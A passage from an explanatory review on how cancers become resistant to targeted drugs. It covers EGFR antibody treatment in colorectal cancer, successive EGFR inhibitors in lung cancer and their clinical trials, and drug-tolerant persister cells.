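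The model also helps explain the five or six months before mutations appear in the blood. Bozic and Nowak cite an estimate that one mutant DNA fragment per milliliter of serum, the liquid part of the blood, corresponds to about 44 million mutant cells in the body. At the growth rate above, resistant cells double about every ten days, so 2,960 cells would reach 44 million in about 140 days, or four and a half months. A single cell that became resistant on the first day of treatment would need about eight months, so mutations that appear after five or six months probably existed before treatment. But the growth rate comes from these same patients' blood, so this is not an independent test. If resistant cells grew faster than the model assumes, they could also have arisen later.

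Bozic and Nowak tested another prediction on 18 other patients who had each developed at least two resistance mutations during EGFR treatment. The most abundant mutation was typically 2.2 times as common in the blood as the second and 4.3 times as common as the third. The model predicted 2.05 and 3.6. These ratios hardly depend on the growth and mutation rates, so the match supports the model's general account of how resistant clones arise and grow but does not confirm the figure of 2,960 cells.

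### Mutation during treatment

A drug could also make resistance more likely by raising the mutation rate. Fahrer (2020), in *Switching off DNA repair*, summarizes evidence for this that Russo and colleagues reported in 2019. When the team treated colorectal cancer cells with targeted drugs, the cells made less of the proteins that repair DNA and more of certain error-prone copying enzymes, and their mutation frequency rose. Some bacteria respond to stress in a similar way, and in both cases the change is temporary.

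*Emerging Insights into Targeted Therapy-Tolerant Persister Cells in Cancer* adds that the team found lower levels of repair proteins in patients' tumors during treatment and in human tumors growing in mice. It remained unclear whether the change itself helps cells tolerate the drug or only produces more variants, some of which happen to be resistant.

Russo, Pompei and colleagues (*A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate*, 2022) added a second stage to Luria and Delbruck's test to measure the mutation rate during treatment. They treated one colorectal cell line with cetuximab and another with cetuximab plus dabrafenib, which blocks BRAF, a protein that KRAS activates. For each line, they grew a population from a single cell and distributed it among 1,920 small wells. The cells multiplied without drugs for about eight generations, to roughly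 20,000 per well, and then received a constant dose.

A few wells developed resistant colonies within four weeks, which the team attributed to cells that had mutated before treatment. In most of the other wells, nearly all the cells died, leaving only persister cells, which survive a normally lethal dose without a resistance mutation. After ten weeks or more, resistant colonies grew in some of these wells too. In the team's simulations, cells that were resistant before treatment were unlikely to take that long to form visible colonies, so the team attributed the late colonies to new mutations in persister cells.

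The share of wells with early colonies gave the mutation rate before treatment, and the share with late colonies gave the rate during treatment. Both calculations use the same principle as Luria and Delbruck's count of empty cultures, with corrections for cell division and death. The daily mutation rate was 7 to 50 times higher in persister cells. The increase per division must be larger still, because only 0.2 to 2.5 percent of these cells were slowly copying their DNA. At the pre-treatment rate, a well would typically have needed more than 100 weeks, and perhaps as many as 1,000, to produce a resistant colony.

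The researchers also applied Luria and Delbruck's original comparison to the persister cells. Across more than 400 wells, the number of persister cells followed a Poisson distribution. Persister cells from before treatment would have formed clones of very unequal size, so the cells probably entered this state in response to the drug, even though some resistance mutations exist beforehand.

Russo and colleagues then added a compound that blocks REV1, one of the error-prone copying enzymes. The compound delayed or prevented resistance in three cell lines, which fits the idea that these enzymes contribute to resistance, though the main comparison used only one experiment per line. The fluctuation test is also limited because it measures how often cells become resistant, regardless of the genetic change responsible, and nobody has watched a cell switch into the persister state. Another group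 had concluded that treatment adds few mutations to the protein-coding genes. Russo and colleagues reply that the increase in mutations is brief and limited to a small group of cells, so sequencing a whole relapsed tumor could easily miss it.

The small wells also made new mutations easier to detect. At Bozic and Nowak's mutation rate, all 1,920 wells together would contain only one or two surviving resistant clones before treatment, compared with about 42 in a single metastasis of a billion cells. In a patient with large metastases, resistant clones that predate treatment have a head start of many cell divisions and are enough to explain a relapse. Mutation during treatment probably matters more when a tumor is very small or when a second drug kills those earlier clones. Researchers don't know how often it causes relapse in patients.

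### When the drug stops

When patients stop taking the antibody, KRAS-mutant clones in the blood decline and the cancer can become sensitive to it again, according to *Immune Resistance and EGFR Antagonists in Colorectal Cancer*. One explanation is that the mutation is a disadvantage without the drug, so sensitive cells outgrow the mutants. But if only the mutants' share of the tumor DNA falls, there may be as many resistant cells as before, with the number of sensitive cells growing around them.

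The CHRONOS trial (2022) used this decline to decide who should receive an EGFR antibody again. It enrolled patients whose metastatic colorectal cancer had become resistant to such an antibody, and gave panitumumab to those whose blood tests showed that the resistant clones had cleared during a break from the antibody. Wu and colleagues describe this second treatment as successful.

If one mutant fragment per milliliter corresponds to 44 million cells, a patient with a clear blood test could still have millions of resistant cells. That would be far more than the roughly 3,000 expected in a billion-cell metastasis before the first treatment, so resistance could return sooner during a second treatment.

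The IMPROVE trial built breaks into treatment from the start, before resistance had appeared. It compared continuous and intermittent panitumumab, both with chemotherapy. Wu and colleagues report that the breaks extended survival and reduced side effects, particularly in patients with tumors on the left side of the colon. As of May 2026, the trial's analysis of circulating tumor DNA had not been published, so it was unclear whether the breaks had helped by holding back resistant clones.

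## EGFR-mutant lung cancer and one drug after another

Some lung cancers have a mutation in EGFR that keeps the receptor active, whereas the EGFR that antibodies block in colorectal cancer is usually normal. Researchers discovered these mutations in 2004, and three generations of drugs against them have since reached patients. Tumors became resistant to each generation, and the third was designed to overcome the main form of resistance to the first two. Mubin and colleagues cite this history as an example of stepwise adaptation, in which successive treatments drive a tumor to evolve further. A stronger claim is that each drug makes the next failure harder to treat.

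### The first drugs and T790M

EGFR is a receptor that spans the cell's outer membrane. The part inside the cell is an enzyme called a kinase. When a growth factor attaches to the outside part, the kinase starts moving phosphate groups from ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, onto the receptor itself. Other proteins bind to these phosphate groups and pass the growth signal on.

Two kinds of EGFR mutation account for most cases of EGFR-mutant lung cancer. One deletes a few amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the part of the kinase encoded by exon 19 of the gene. The other, L858R, replaces leucine (L) at position 858 with arginine (R). Either one keeps the kinase working without a growth factor, and the tumor cells come to depend on the constant signal. About 10 to 15 percent of US patients with non-small-cell lung cancer have an EGFR mutation, as do about half of patients in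 Asia, according to Dana-Farber's *Chemotherapy Combination Boosts Overall Survival* (2025). The TRACERx study found that the mutation is almost always on the trunk of the tumor's family tree.

Gefitinib and erlotinib are small molecules that enter the cell and compete with ATP by binding reversibly to the pocket it normally occupies. Many patients relapse after 9 to 14 months on drugs of the first two generations, according to *Resistance to third-generation EGFR TKIs*. In about half of patients, tests then find a second EGFR mutation, T790M, which replaces threonine at position 790 with methionine. Methionine is bulkier and obstructs the drug, but ATP still fits and binds more tightly than before. The kinase starts working again even though the patient is still taking the drug.

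A change to a single DNA letter is enough to produce T790M, and Mubin and colleagues list it among the mutations that may exist at low frequency before treatment.

### Osimertinib and C797S

A drug that bonds permanently to the receptor does not have to keep competing with ATP. The second-generation drugs afatinib and dacomitinib form such a bond with a cysteine at position 797, on the edge of the pocket. But they also block normal EGFR in healthy skin and gut, which limits the dose patients can tolerate. Osimertinib, the main third-generation drug, bonds to the same cysteine. Its shape lets it fit the pocket despite the bulky methionine, and it largely spares the normal receptor. *ML-QSAR and Fragment Selectivity for the Identification of Fourth-Generation EGFRL858R/T790M/C797S Inhibitors* reports that osimertinib was first used in 2015, for cancers that had developed T790M on an earlier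 drug, and was approved as a first treatment in 2018.

The C797S mutation replaces the cysteine with serine. Osimertinib bonds permanently to cysteine's sulfur atom, but serine has an oxygen atom in that place, which does not react with the drug, so the permanent bond can no longer form.

When a tumor has both the T790M and C797S mutations, treatment depends on whether they are on the same copy of the EGFR gene. If they are on different copies, gefitinib can in principle block the receptors with C797S while osimertinib blocks those with T790M. If they are on the same copy, the resulting receptor resists both drugs, and *Mechanism-Matched Pharmacology of Resistance in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC* calls combining them ineffective. The two mutations are usually on the same copy, according to *Precision navigation through the labyrinth*.

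Patients who start with osimertinib generally don't develop T790M. If they later develop C797S alone, gefitinib should still bind to the receptor. C797S is therefore easier to treat, at least in principle, in a patient who never took gefitinib.

### Escapes outside the receptor

Tumor cells can also stop depending on EGFR. MET, another growth receptor on the cell surface, activates some of the same signals inside the cell. A cell that gains many extra copies of the MET gene (MET amplification) can keep growing even when osimertinib blocks EGFR completely. *Targeting Classical EGFR Mutations in Lung Cancer* (Uehara, Hatano and colleagues, 2026) reports MET amplification in 17 to 31 percent of tumor samples from patients whose cancer had become resistant to osimertinib or a similar drug. Other tumors gain extra copies of the gene for HER2, a receptor related to EGFR, or acquire mutations in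 KRAS, BRAF or other proteins that pass the signal on.

The most drastic form of resistance is a change of cell type. Most EGFR-mutant lung cancers are adenocarcinomas, whose cells resemble those that line glands. In up to 15 percent of resistant cases, according to Uehara and colleagues, the cells turn into another type, most often small-cell lung cancer, which grows fast and spreads early. The transformed cells typically keep the original EGFR mutation but no longer depend on the receptor, so a better EGFR drug would not help. Doctors usually switch to chemotherapy for small-cell lung cancer. Tumors that change this way have often lost RB1 and TP53, two genes that restrain cell division. But doctors need a new tissue sample to recognize the change reliably, because a blood test for mutations does not show what the cells look like.

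### How the order of drugs changes the escapes

In the FLAURA trial, patients received either osimertinib or an older drug as their first treatment, which let researchers compare how tumors became resistant to each. Chmielecki, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Candidate mechanisms of acquired resistance to first-line osimertinib*, analyzed tumor DNA in blood samples from 254 of these patients, taken before treatment and again when the cancer worsened or the patient stopped the drug. They compared the results with those of AURA3, an earlier trial of osimertinib in patients whose tumors had developed T790M on another drug.

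| Change found in the blood | After gefitinib or erlotinib (145 patients) | After osimertinib as first treatment (109 patients) | After osimertinib as second treatment (AURA3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New T790M | 44% | 0% | present before osimertinib |
| C797S | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| MET amplification | 6% | 16% | 18% |

Using osimertinib first eliminated T790M as a route to resistance, and C797S was less than half as common as when osimertinib was used second. Other studies found the same pattern, but their estimates vary widely. *Rapidly evolving therapeutic advances for classical EGFR-mutant NSCLC* reports rates of mutation at position 797 of about 8 percent after first-line osimertinib and 17 percent after second-line, while *Resistance to third-generation EGFR TKIs* gives overlapping ranges of 6 to 24 percent and 10 to 26 percent.

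FLAURA's 6 percent is only seven patients, and the analysis probably missed late cases because patients who were still doing well on osimertinib had not yet given a second sample. MET amplification tends to appear in the first year of treatment and C797S afterwards. In FLAURA, 11 of the 15 patients who had taken osimertinib for the shortest time had MET amplification.

Resistance mechanisms also became more varied. Among patients with an identifiable mechanism, 90 percent of those on the older drugs had T790M, while the most common change after osimertinib, MET amplification, appeared in 45 percent. The share with two or more changes at once was 20 percent after the older drugs and 39 percent after osimertinib. *The great need to overcome osimertinib resistance* reports, for example, that 7 percent of patients had both MET amplification and C797S after second-line osimertinib. Patients with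 more than one change may need a combination of drugs.

The team found no candidate mechanism in 65 percent of the osimertinib patients and 51 percent of the others. Some of these patients had stopped treatment for side effects or other reasons, so their tumors were probably not resistant. Blood tests also tend to miss extra gene copies and would have missed a change of cell type. Other tumors may contain persister cells, which have no resistance mutation to detect.

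Some resistance may also have started before treatment. Chmielecki and colleagues had pre-treatment tumor tissue from 104 patients, 23 of whom responded poorly to whichever drug they received. Twenty of the 23 had a change in at least one of six genes, including MET and HER2, compared with 18 of the other 81. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the team chose these genes by comparing the same two groups.

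### Three trials of a first treatment

FLAURA, FLAURA2 and MARIPOSA were randomized trials in patients who had advanced lung cancer with an EGFR exon 19 deletion or L858R mutation and no earlier treatment for advanced disease. The table gives hazard ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Trial | Treatments compared (patients) | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Median survival in months | Hazard ratio for death |
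|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | Osimertinib (279) or gefitinib/erlotinib (277) | 0.46 (0.37–0.57) | 38.6 or 31.8 | 0.80 (0.64–1.00) |
| FLAURA2 | Osimertinib plus chemotherapy (279) or osimertinib (278) | 0.62 (0.48–0.80) | 47.5 or 37.6 | 0.72 (0.59–0.88) |
| MARIPOSA | Amivantamab plus lazertinib (429) or osimertinib (429) | 0.70 (0.58–0.85) | not reached or 36.7 | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |

In FLAURA, the median time until the cancer worsened or the patient died was 18.9 months with osimertinib and 10.2 months with the older drugs. Patients on an older drug could switch to osimertinib if T790M appeared. The trial therefore also tested whether doctors should hold osimertinib in reserve, and survival was longer when they gave it first.

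FLAURA2 added chemotherapy, which can also kill cells that no longer need EGFR, from the start of treatment. Patients in the combination group received osimertinib with two chemotherapy drugs, pemetrexed and either cisplatin or carboplatin, for four three-week cycles, then continued on osimertinib and pemetrexed. OncLive's *Osimertinib Plus Chemotherapy Sustains OS Benefit at 5 Years* (2026) reports results up to September 28, 2026. After five years, 41.0 percent of patients on the combination were alive, compared with 26.9 percent on osimertinib alone. The five-year analysis was exploratory, but the earlier final analysis had already shown longer survival with the combination (hazard ratio 0.77).

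Chemotherapy is also a standard next treatment when osimertinib alone stops working. FLAURA2 therefore partly compares giving two treatments together with giving them in sequence. A cell that resists both is much rarer than one that resists either, which is also partly why drug combinations cure some leukemias and lymphomas. FLAURA2 shows no sign of a cure so far. About 17 percent of the combination patients who were alive at four years died during the fifth, only slightly fewer than the 21 or 22 percent in each of the two years before. Patients on the combination lived longer but had more severe side effects, which affected 73 percent of them, compared with 36 percent of patients on osimertinib alone.

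In AENEAS2, a Chinese trial of 624 patients, adding chemotherapy to aumolertinib, another third-generation drug, produced a similar delay. Uehara and colleagues report that the median time to progression or death was 28.9 months with the combination and 18.9 months with aumolertinib alone.

The MARIPOSA trial tested a pair of drugs meant to block an escape route in advance. Amivantamab is an antibody that attaches to both EGFR and MET, and lazertinib is a third-generation drug similar to osimertinib. *Overall Survival with Amivantamab-Lazertinib in EGFR-Mutated Advanced NSCLC* (2025) reports that 60 percent of patients on the pair were alive after three years, compared with 51 percent on osimertinib. Severe side effects, including skin problems and blood clots, occurred in 80 percent of patients on the pair and 52 percent on osimertinib.

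More than half of the patients on the pair were still alive at that analysis, so their median survival was unknown. Johnson & Johnson, which makes both drugs, projects a gain of more than a year. The projection assumes a constant death rate in each group, which would put the median at 36.7 / 0.75, or about 49 months. The same calculation for FLAURA2 gives 37.6 / 0.72, or about 52 months, but the actual median was 47.5, so the projection for MARIPOSA could also be too high. No trial has compared the two combinations directly.

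### Fourth-generation inhibitors

Fourth-generation drugs are meant to block EGFR without bonding to cysteine 797. Some compete with ATP for the pocket where it binds, others attach to a second pocket nearby and change the kinase's shape, and a third group uses both pockets. EAI045, an early compound that targets the second pocket, worked in laboratory models only when combined with the antibody cetuximab, because active EGFR molecules pair up and the pairing restricts access to that pocket.

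Uehara and colleagues found that no fourth-generation drug had been approved as of July 2026. They report that tumors shrank in 36.4 percent of patients who received silevertinib, a drug in early trials, and that the study of another, BBT-176, ended early. *Resistance to EGFR Inhibitors in NSCLC* adds that trials of BLU-945 and BLU-701, which had looked promising in animals, also stopped, and that the reasons for stopping BLU-945 were related to its sponsor. Two other candidates, JIN-A02 and QLH11811, were still being studied.

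*Comparative profiling of osimertinib and fourth-generation EGFR inhibitors* tested several of these drugs side by side and found large differences in which mutant receptors they block. Silevertinib is weaker against receptors that also have T790M, so it suits patients who started with osimertinib better than those who started with gefitinib. But few patients who start with osimertinib develop C797S, so even a very good drug against it would help only a minority of them.

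Rarer changes in EGFR are also hard to treat. The ORCHARD trial combined osimertinib with necitumumab, an antibody against EGFR, in patients with extra copies of the EGFR gene or one of several uncommon mutations. Tumors shrank in 11 percent of patients, and all who responded had extra copies of the gene.

### Is the next failure harder to treat?

The best support for the claim is EGFR with both the T790M and C797S mutations. Gefitinib selects for T790M, osimertinib then selects for C797S, and a receptor with both is resistant to every approved drug that blocks the kinase. Patients who start with osimertinib, the stronger drug, largely avoid this double mutation, so the problem comes from giving gefitinib first.

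It is also harder to find a drug that targets the cause of resistance after osimertinib. Nearly half of the patients who became resistant to gefitinib or erlotinib had T790M, and osimertinib worked against it. MET amplification is less common but also treatable. The SAFFRON trial enrolled 338 patients whose cancer had worsened on osimertinib and whose tumors had extra MET genes or very high levels of the MET protein. OncLive's *SAFFRON Data Reveal New Global SOC in EGFR+ NSCLC With MET Overexpression* (2026) reports that patients who continued osimertinib and added savolitinib, a drug that blocks MET, lived a median of 17.8 months, compared with 12.9 months on chemotherapy. But the cancer worsened or the patient died after a median of only 7.6 months on the two drugs and 5.4 months on chemotherapy.

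Doctors can also use drugs that do not depend on how the tumor became resistant. Sacituzumab tirumotecan is an antibody that carries chemotherapy to tumor cells. Uehara and colleagues describe a trial of 376 patients whose cancer had worsened on EGFR drugs. The median time to progression or death was 8.3 months with sacituzumab tirumotecan and 4.3 months with standard chemotherapy, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.60 (0.44–0.82).

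These periods are much shorter than the 17 to 19 months that osimertinib typically provides as a first treatment. But later treatments begin when patients are sicker and have more tumor cells, so the difference alone does not show that osimertinib made the cancer harder to treat. FLAURA allows a fairer comparison because patients were randomly assigned their first drug. Osimertinib lengthened the median time to progression or death by 8.7 months and median survival by 6.8 months. Subtracting the medians is a rough method, but it suggests that patients who started with osimertinib lived about two months less after progression. One likely reason is that they had already used the best drug, while many of the others could still switch to it. Chmielecki and colleagues also note that patients who started with osimertinib went longer before their cancer worsened a second time, on the next treatment.

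Chmielecki and colleagues also found no signs of new or more aggressive types of resistance after osimertinib. Several of them worked for AstraZeneca, which makes the drug, and their blood tests could not detect a change to small-cell cancer, the form of resistance that worries doctors most. But doctors had already seen that change in patients on gefitinib and erlotinib, so osimertinib did not introduce it.

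Survival increased even as tumors became resistant in more varied ways. Median survival was 31.8 months with gefitinib or erlotinib in FLAURA, between 36.7 and 38.6 months with osimertinib alone in all three trials, and 47.5 months with osimertinib plus chemotherapy in FLAURA2. Other care may have improved between the trials, but the randomized comparisons within them support each increase. The next drug has become harder to choose, but so far this has offset only part of the gain in survival.

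A more intensive first treatment does not always increase the variety of resistance mechanisms either. Uehara and colleagues report similar resistance changes in the blood of FLAURA2 patients treated with and without chemotherapy. In MARIPOSA, patients given amivantamab and lazertinib developed MET amplification and new EGFR mutations much less often than those given osimertinib. RB1 losses and TP53 mutations were also less common, which suggests a lower risk of small-cell cancer, though only tissue samples could confirm this.

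Blocking MET from the start of treatment may help patients whose tumors already make too much of it. In FLOWERS, a small trial of 44 such patients, the median time to progression or death was 19.6 months with osimertinib plus savolitinib and 9.3 months with osimertinib alone. AstraZeneca announced in *Tagrisso plus Orpathys demonstrated statistically significant and highly clinically meaningful improvement* (2026) that the same combination also delayed progression in another trial of patients with high MET levels.

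## Cells that survive a lethal dose without a resistance mutation

Mutations such as T790M can let a lung cancer grow during treatment with an EGFR inhibitor. In laboratory experiments, however, most cells that survive the first weeks of the drug have no such mutation. Much of the research on these cells, called persister cells, uses PC9, a human lung cancer cell line with an exon 19 deletion in EGFR. EGFR inhibitors kill or stop nearly all PC9 cells, so the exceptions are easy to find.

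### Nine days in the drug

Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *A chromatin-mediated reversible drug tolerant state in cancer cell subpopulations*, treated PC9 cells with gefitinib or erlotinib at 2 micromolar, more than 100 times the concentration that kills half the cells in three days. They renewed the drug every three days, and after nine days about 0.3 percent of the cells were still alive. Most of these had stopped dividing. Patients on standard erlotinib treatment also reach a concentration of 2 micromolar, according to *Single-cell transcriptional changes associated with drug tolerance and response to combination therapies*.

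A survival rate of three in a thousand is too high for a rare mutation to explain. Populations the team grew from single PC9 cells produced persisters at about the same rate. EGFR was still blocked in the survivors, so they had not pumped the drug out. When the team removed the drug, the persisters began to multiply and became sensitive again within nine doublings.

About a fifth of the persisters eventually started dividing while the drug was still present. Sharma and colleagues called their descendants expanded persisters. These cells were about 500 times less sensitive to the drug than the original line, and the team could grow them in it indefinitely. They had neither T790M nor extra copies of MET. They also survived the chemotherapy drug cisplatin better than the original cells. Without the drug they too became sensitive again, but only after about 90 doublings.

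The team traced this state to chromatin, which is DNA together with the histone proteins it winds around. Chemical tags on the histones influence which genes a cell uses, and a cell can pass a pattern of gene activity to its daughters without changing the DNA sequence. Persisters made more KDM5A, an enzyme that removes methyl tags from one of the histones, and had fewer of those tags. When the team reduced KDM5A, untreated cells grew normally but far fewer cells survived the drug. Persisters also depended on signals from IGF-1R, another growth receptor.

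An attempt to replicate the study confirmed only its initial finding, that a small fraction of cells survive the drug. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, found that about 6 percent of PC9 cells survived the same dose of erlotinib, 2 micromolar. Their cells were much less sensitive to the drug than those in the original study, so this dose was only about 13 times the half-lethal concentration. At 20 micromolar, about 1 percent survived. The project stopped before testing the roles of KDM5A and IGF-1R, but *Diverse Functions of KDM5 in Cancer* reports that later studies in several other cell models supported the finding on KDM5A.

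The surviving fraction also depends on how researchers count survivors. *Induction of Multiple Alternative Mitogenic Signaling Pathways* notes that fewer than half of PC9 cells undergo apoptosis, the cell's self-destruction program, in response to gefitinib. Many others may only stop dividing, so whether a cell counts as a persister or as slow to die depends partly on when the experiment ends.

### Tolerance and resistance

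Persisters tolerate a drug, whereas cells with T790M resist it. The distinction rests on dose, duration and inheritance:

| | Tolerance | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The cell survives a dose that kills most others, but does not grow | The cell grows at that dose |
| Duration | Days or weeks | As long as treatment lasts |
| Inheritance | Descendants become sensitive again once the drug is gone | Descendants stay resistant without the drug |

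Ordinary persisters fit the definition of tolerance, but expanded persisters are harder to classify. They can grow indefinitely at a dose that kills the original cells, so by dose and duration they are resistant. Yet they have no known resistance mutation, and their descendants eventually lose the protection.

Ninety doublings may take only a few months in a dish, but tumors usually grow more slowly. At the ten-day doubling time that Bozic and Nowak used for colorectal metastases, nine doublings would take three months and ninety would take two and a half years, which is longer than osimertinib typically controls a lung cancer. A treatment break of a few months might therefore restore sensitivity in ordinary persisters but not in expanded ones.

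Inheritance is thus a matter of degree, usefully measured by how many cell generations the protection lasts after the drug is gone. Expanded persisters meet Lewontin's condition of inheritance while their state lasts, so a drug can select for them much as it selects for mutants. A persister that never divides cannot contribute to evolution in this way. Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive cancer therapy*, likewise describe states of gene activity that treatment favors and that daughter cells partly inherit. They place drug sensitivity on a spectrum instead of dividing cells into sensitive and resistant.

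### Persisters that keep dividing

Cells descended from the same ancestor can also share a tendency to become a particular kind of persister. In *Cycling cancer persister cells arise from lineages with distinct programs*, Oren, Tsabar and colleagues (2021) filmed PC9 cells during 14 days of osimertinib and followed 1,135 lineages, each starting from one cell. At the end, 8 percent of the lineages still had a living cell. The survivors had divided anywhere from zero to seven times. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the original cells had produced a colony of more than six cells.

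To learn what distinguished the dividing persisters, the team gave each cell a DNA barcode and a gene for a red fluorescent protein. The cells made the protein only until the third day of treatment. After that, each division split the remaining protein between two daughters, so the dimmest cells had divided the most. For each cell, the team could measure gene activity along with ancestry, from the barcode, and recent divisions, from the brightness.

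Almost two thirds of the surviving lineages contained only dividing persisters or only non-dividing ones, far more than expected by chance. When the team treated two separate cultures from the same barcoded population, the same lineages tended to form large colonies in both. Lineage size in one culture accounted for 81 percent of the variation in lineage size in the other.

Both kinds of persister became sensitive to the drug again after growing without it for a time, and the genes typical of dividing persisters were not unusually active before treatment. The lineages with matching barcodes therefore seem to have inherited a readiness to respond to the drug in a certain way, rather than resistance itself. *IRS1 phosphorylation underlies the non-stochastic probability of cancer cells to persist (2021)* also concludes that a cell's chance of persisting is not purely random. Iyer, Alva and colleagues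 (2025) connect persistence to inherited cell states in *Inheritable cell-states shape drug-persister correlations and population dynamics in cancer cells*.

Russo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of colorectal persisters per well varied only as much as chance predicts. The two results may be compatible. Most barcodes in Oren's experiment were still present after 14 days, so most lineages could produce some persisters. The lineages differed more in whether those persisters kept dividing.

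### Early and late mutants

Persisters can also acquire a lasting resistance mutation. In *Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant*, Hata, Niederst and colleagues (2016) put 5,000 PC9 cells in each of more than 1,200 wells and treated them with gefitinib. After two weeks, 5 to 10 percent of the wells contained a fast-growing colony, and the others held only a few persisters. The team tested 50 of the early colonies, and all of them had T790M.

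These colonies came from mutants that existed before treatment. When the team barcoded PC9 cells and treated five copies of the population separately, about 90 percent of the barcodes that became common in one copy also became common in at least two others. The team estimated that one in 25,000 to 50,000 untreated cells already carried T790M, too few for standard sequencing to detect.

The researchers then continued gefitinib treatment in 16 cultures that had not formed early colonies. After 12 to 16 weeks the cells had multiplied, but they were only partly resistant and still had no detectable T790M. Five of the 16 later acquired the mutation. In three late cultures that the team sampled repeatedly, it first appeared after 34, 43 and 47 weeks, and the mutants took over within about a month. Some of the cultures without T790M had mutations in other genes, including KRAS and BRAF, but the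 team could not tell whether these caused the resistance.

A rare T790M cell could have been present from the start and gone undetected. To check this, Hata and colleagues grew ten new populations from single PC9 cells. None produced early colonies, but 8 of 14 cultures from one population eventually acquired T790M. The team also added single, fluorescently labeled T790M cells to wells of unlabeled cells and found that most of the resulting colonies appeared within two weeks. Given that timing, the probability that the late mutants had been present from the start but overlooked was 0.6 percent.

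PC9 cells showed a similar split in a later experiment with gefitinib. In *APOBEC3 Activity Promotes the Survival and Evolution of Drug-Tolerant Persister Cells*, one group of cultures became resistant after about 30 to 40 days and another after 60 to 100 days.

### A reservoir for new mutations

Hata and colleagues also tested whether a drug that eliminates T790M cells would eliminate persisters too. They used WZ4002, an experimental drug that blocks EGFR even when it has T790M, and AEW541, which blocks IGF-1R. After two weeks, the wells contained:

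| Treatment | Early T790M colonies | Persisters |
|---|---|---|
| Gefitinib | yes | yes |
| WZ4002 | no | yes |
| Gefitinib plus AEW541 | yes | no |

A better EGFR inhibitor therefore removes one source of relapse but leaves the persisters, which keep the population alive and have a small chance of acquiring a new resistance mutation each time they divide. In the team's mathematical model, the chance that a small culture acquires T790M is proportional to the number of persisters, their division rate and their mutation rate. That chance rises exponentially with time if the number of persisters is slowly growing. The team observed new T790M mutations in 1.5 percent of persister cultures over 16 weeks, roughly as the model predicted.

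Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.3 percent of a billion-cell metastasis, or three million cells, survives as persisters. Each divides once every two weeks, deaths keep their number constant, and a particular resistance mutation occurs once per billion divisions. The persisters would complete 78 million divisions in a year, so the chance that at least one acquires the mutation would be about 8 percent. With ten such metastases, it would be a little over half. Killing every existing mutant on the first day would not change these figures, but killing 99 percent of the persisters would reduce the risk from one metastasis about a hundredfold. If treatment also raises the mutation rate, as Russo and colleagues found in colorectal cells, the risk is higher.

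*Mitochondrial niches of residual disease in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ramirez and colleagues in which the descendants of a single persister became resistant in different ways.

The origin of a mutant also affected how well the next drug worked. WZ4002 blocked EGFR in both early and late T790M cells, but it killed fewer of the late ones. In mice, it shrank tumors grown from an early mutant line but only slowed the growth of tumors from a late one. The gene activity of the late cells still resembled that of persisters, which suggests that they had kept some of the protection that helped their ancestors survive.

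Hata and colleagues found a similar difference among seven cell lines from patients whose cancers had developed T790M. WZ4002 readily killed three of the lines but was less effective against the other four, which came from the patients who had done well longest on their first EGFR drug. Those four cancers may have evolved from persisters, but seven patients are too few to establish this, and nobody had observed when the T790M mutations arose.

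### Attempts to kill persisters

Sharma and colleagues tested 13 compounds together with erlotinib. Five almost completely prevented expanded persisters from appearing: the IGF-1R inhibitor AEW541 and four inhibitors of histone deacetylases (HDACs), enzymes that remove another kind of histone tag. The other eight had no visible effect. On their own, the five effective compounds did little to PC9 cells.

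Expanded persisters still appeared when the team gave an HDAC inhibitor for nine days and stopped it before starting erlotinib. Sensitive cells kept producing new persisters, so the drug added to erlotinib had to be present throughout treatment. Even continuous treatment with the EGFR and IGF-1R inhibitors left a few colonies, and these had the T790M mutation. Preventing relapse in such a population therefore requires a treatment that works against both persisters and mutants.

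By 2010 the same group had begun a trial of erlotinib with a chromatin-modifying drug in lung cancer patients. They mentioned encouraging early results in some patients whose cancers were already resistant, but gave no figures. Jeff Settleman, a senior member of the team, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Treatment resistance in some cancer cells may be reversible* (2010) that it was essential to learn whether the laboratory results would carry over to patients.

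Hata and colleagues instead targeted two proteins that protect cells from apoptosis. Adding navitoclax, which blocks both proteins, to WZ4002 killed more of the late T790M cells and shrank tumors in mice. In 2016 the team reported plans for a trial of navitoclax with osimertinib in patients whose cancers had become resistant to their first EGFR drug.

Later experiments have added more candidates:

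- *Prevalence and Actionability of MTAP Loss in Oncogene-Driven Lung Cancer* reports that AMG 193, which blocks an enzyme called PRMT5, suppressed the regrowth of persisters in a lung cancer cell line. The approach is meant for tumors that have lost the MTAP gene.
- In *Prolonging lung cancer response to EGFR inhibition by targeting the selective advantage*, adding sorafenib to osimertinib delayed tumor growth in mice by about three weeks, even without a pre-existing population of resistant cells.
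- *HDAC5, an early osimertinib-responsive gene, is a novel therapeutic target* proposes blocking one particular HDAC, and traces osimertinib tolerance partly to increased production of IGF-1R.

A treatment can also reduce the number of persisters while leaving the most dangerous ones, those that are dividing. Oren and colleagues tested a compound that blocks GPX4, an enzyme that protects cells from a form of oxidative damage, and the estrogen-receptor drug fulvestrant. Each lowered the total number of persisters, but a larger share of the remaining cells were dividing. Dividing persisters burn more fatty acids, and etomoxir, which interferes with fatty acid burning, reduced both the total and the dividing share. Judging a drug against persisters therefore requires measuring how many survivors are dividing as well as how many there are.

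Liang and colleagues list several strategies for use early in treatment, including immune cells engineered to attack persisters and a short course of an IGF-1R inhibitor alongside osimertinib. The evidence they give is preclinical. For example, engineered immune cells eliminated persister-like cells carrying the surface protein TROP2, but the experiments used mice without a normal immune system, so they cannot show how the treatment would work in a patient or what harm it would do.

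Sacituzumab tirumotecan, the antibody that carries chemotherapy, also targets TROP2. Its trial enrolled patients whose cancers were already growing again, so it did not test whether killing persisters early prevents relapse. FLAURA2 did add chemotherapy to osimertinib from the start, but showed no sign of a cure. That would be consistent with persisters surviving both treatments, as Sharma's expanded persisters survived cisplatin, but the trial's survival figures cannot identify which cells remained.

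### Persisters and residual tumor in patients

The cells left in a patient after successful treatment, called minimal residual disease, may differ from persisters in a dish. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers identify persisters by testing how cells behave in a drug, whereas minimal residual disease refers only to how much cancer remains. A blood test can detect tumor DNA without showing whether it came from persisters, resistant mutants or a mixture.

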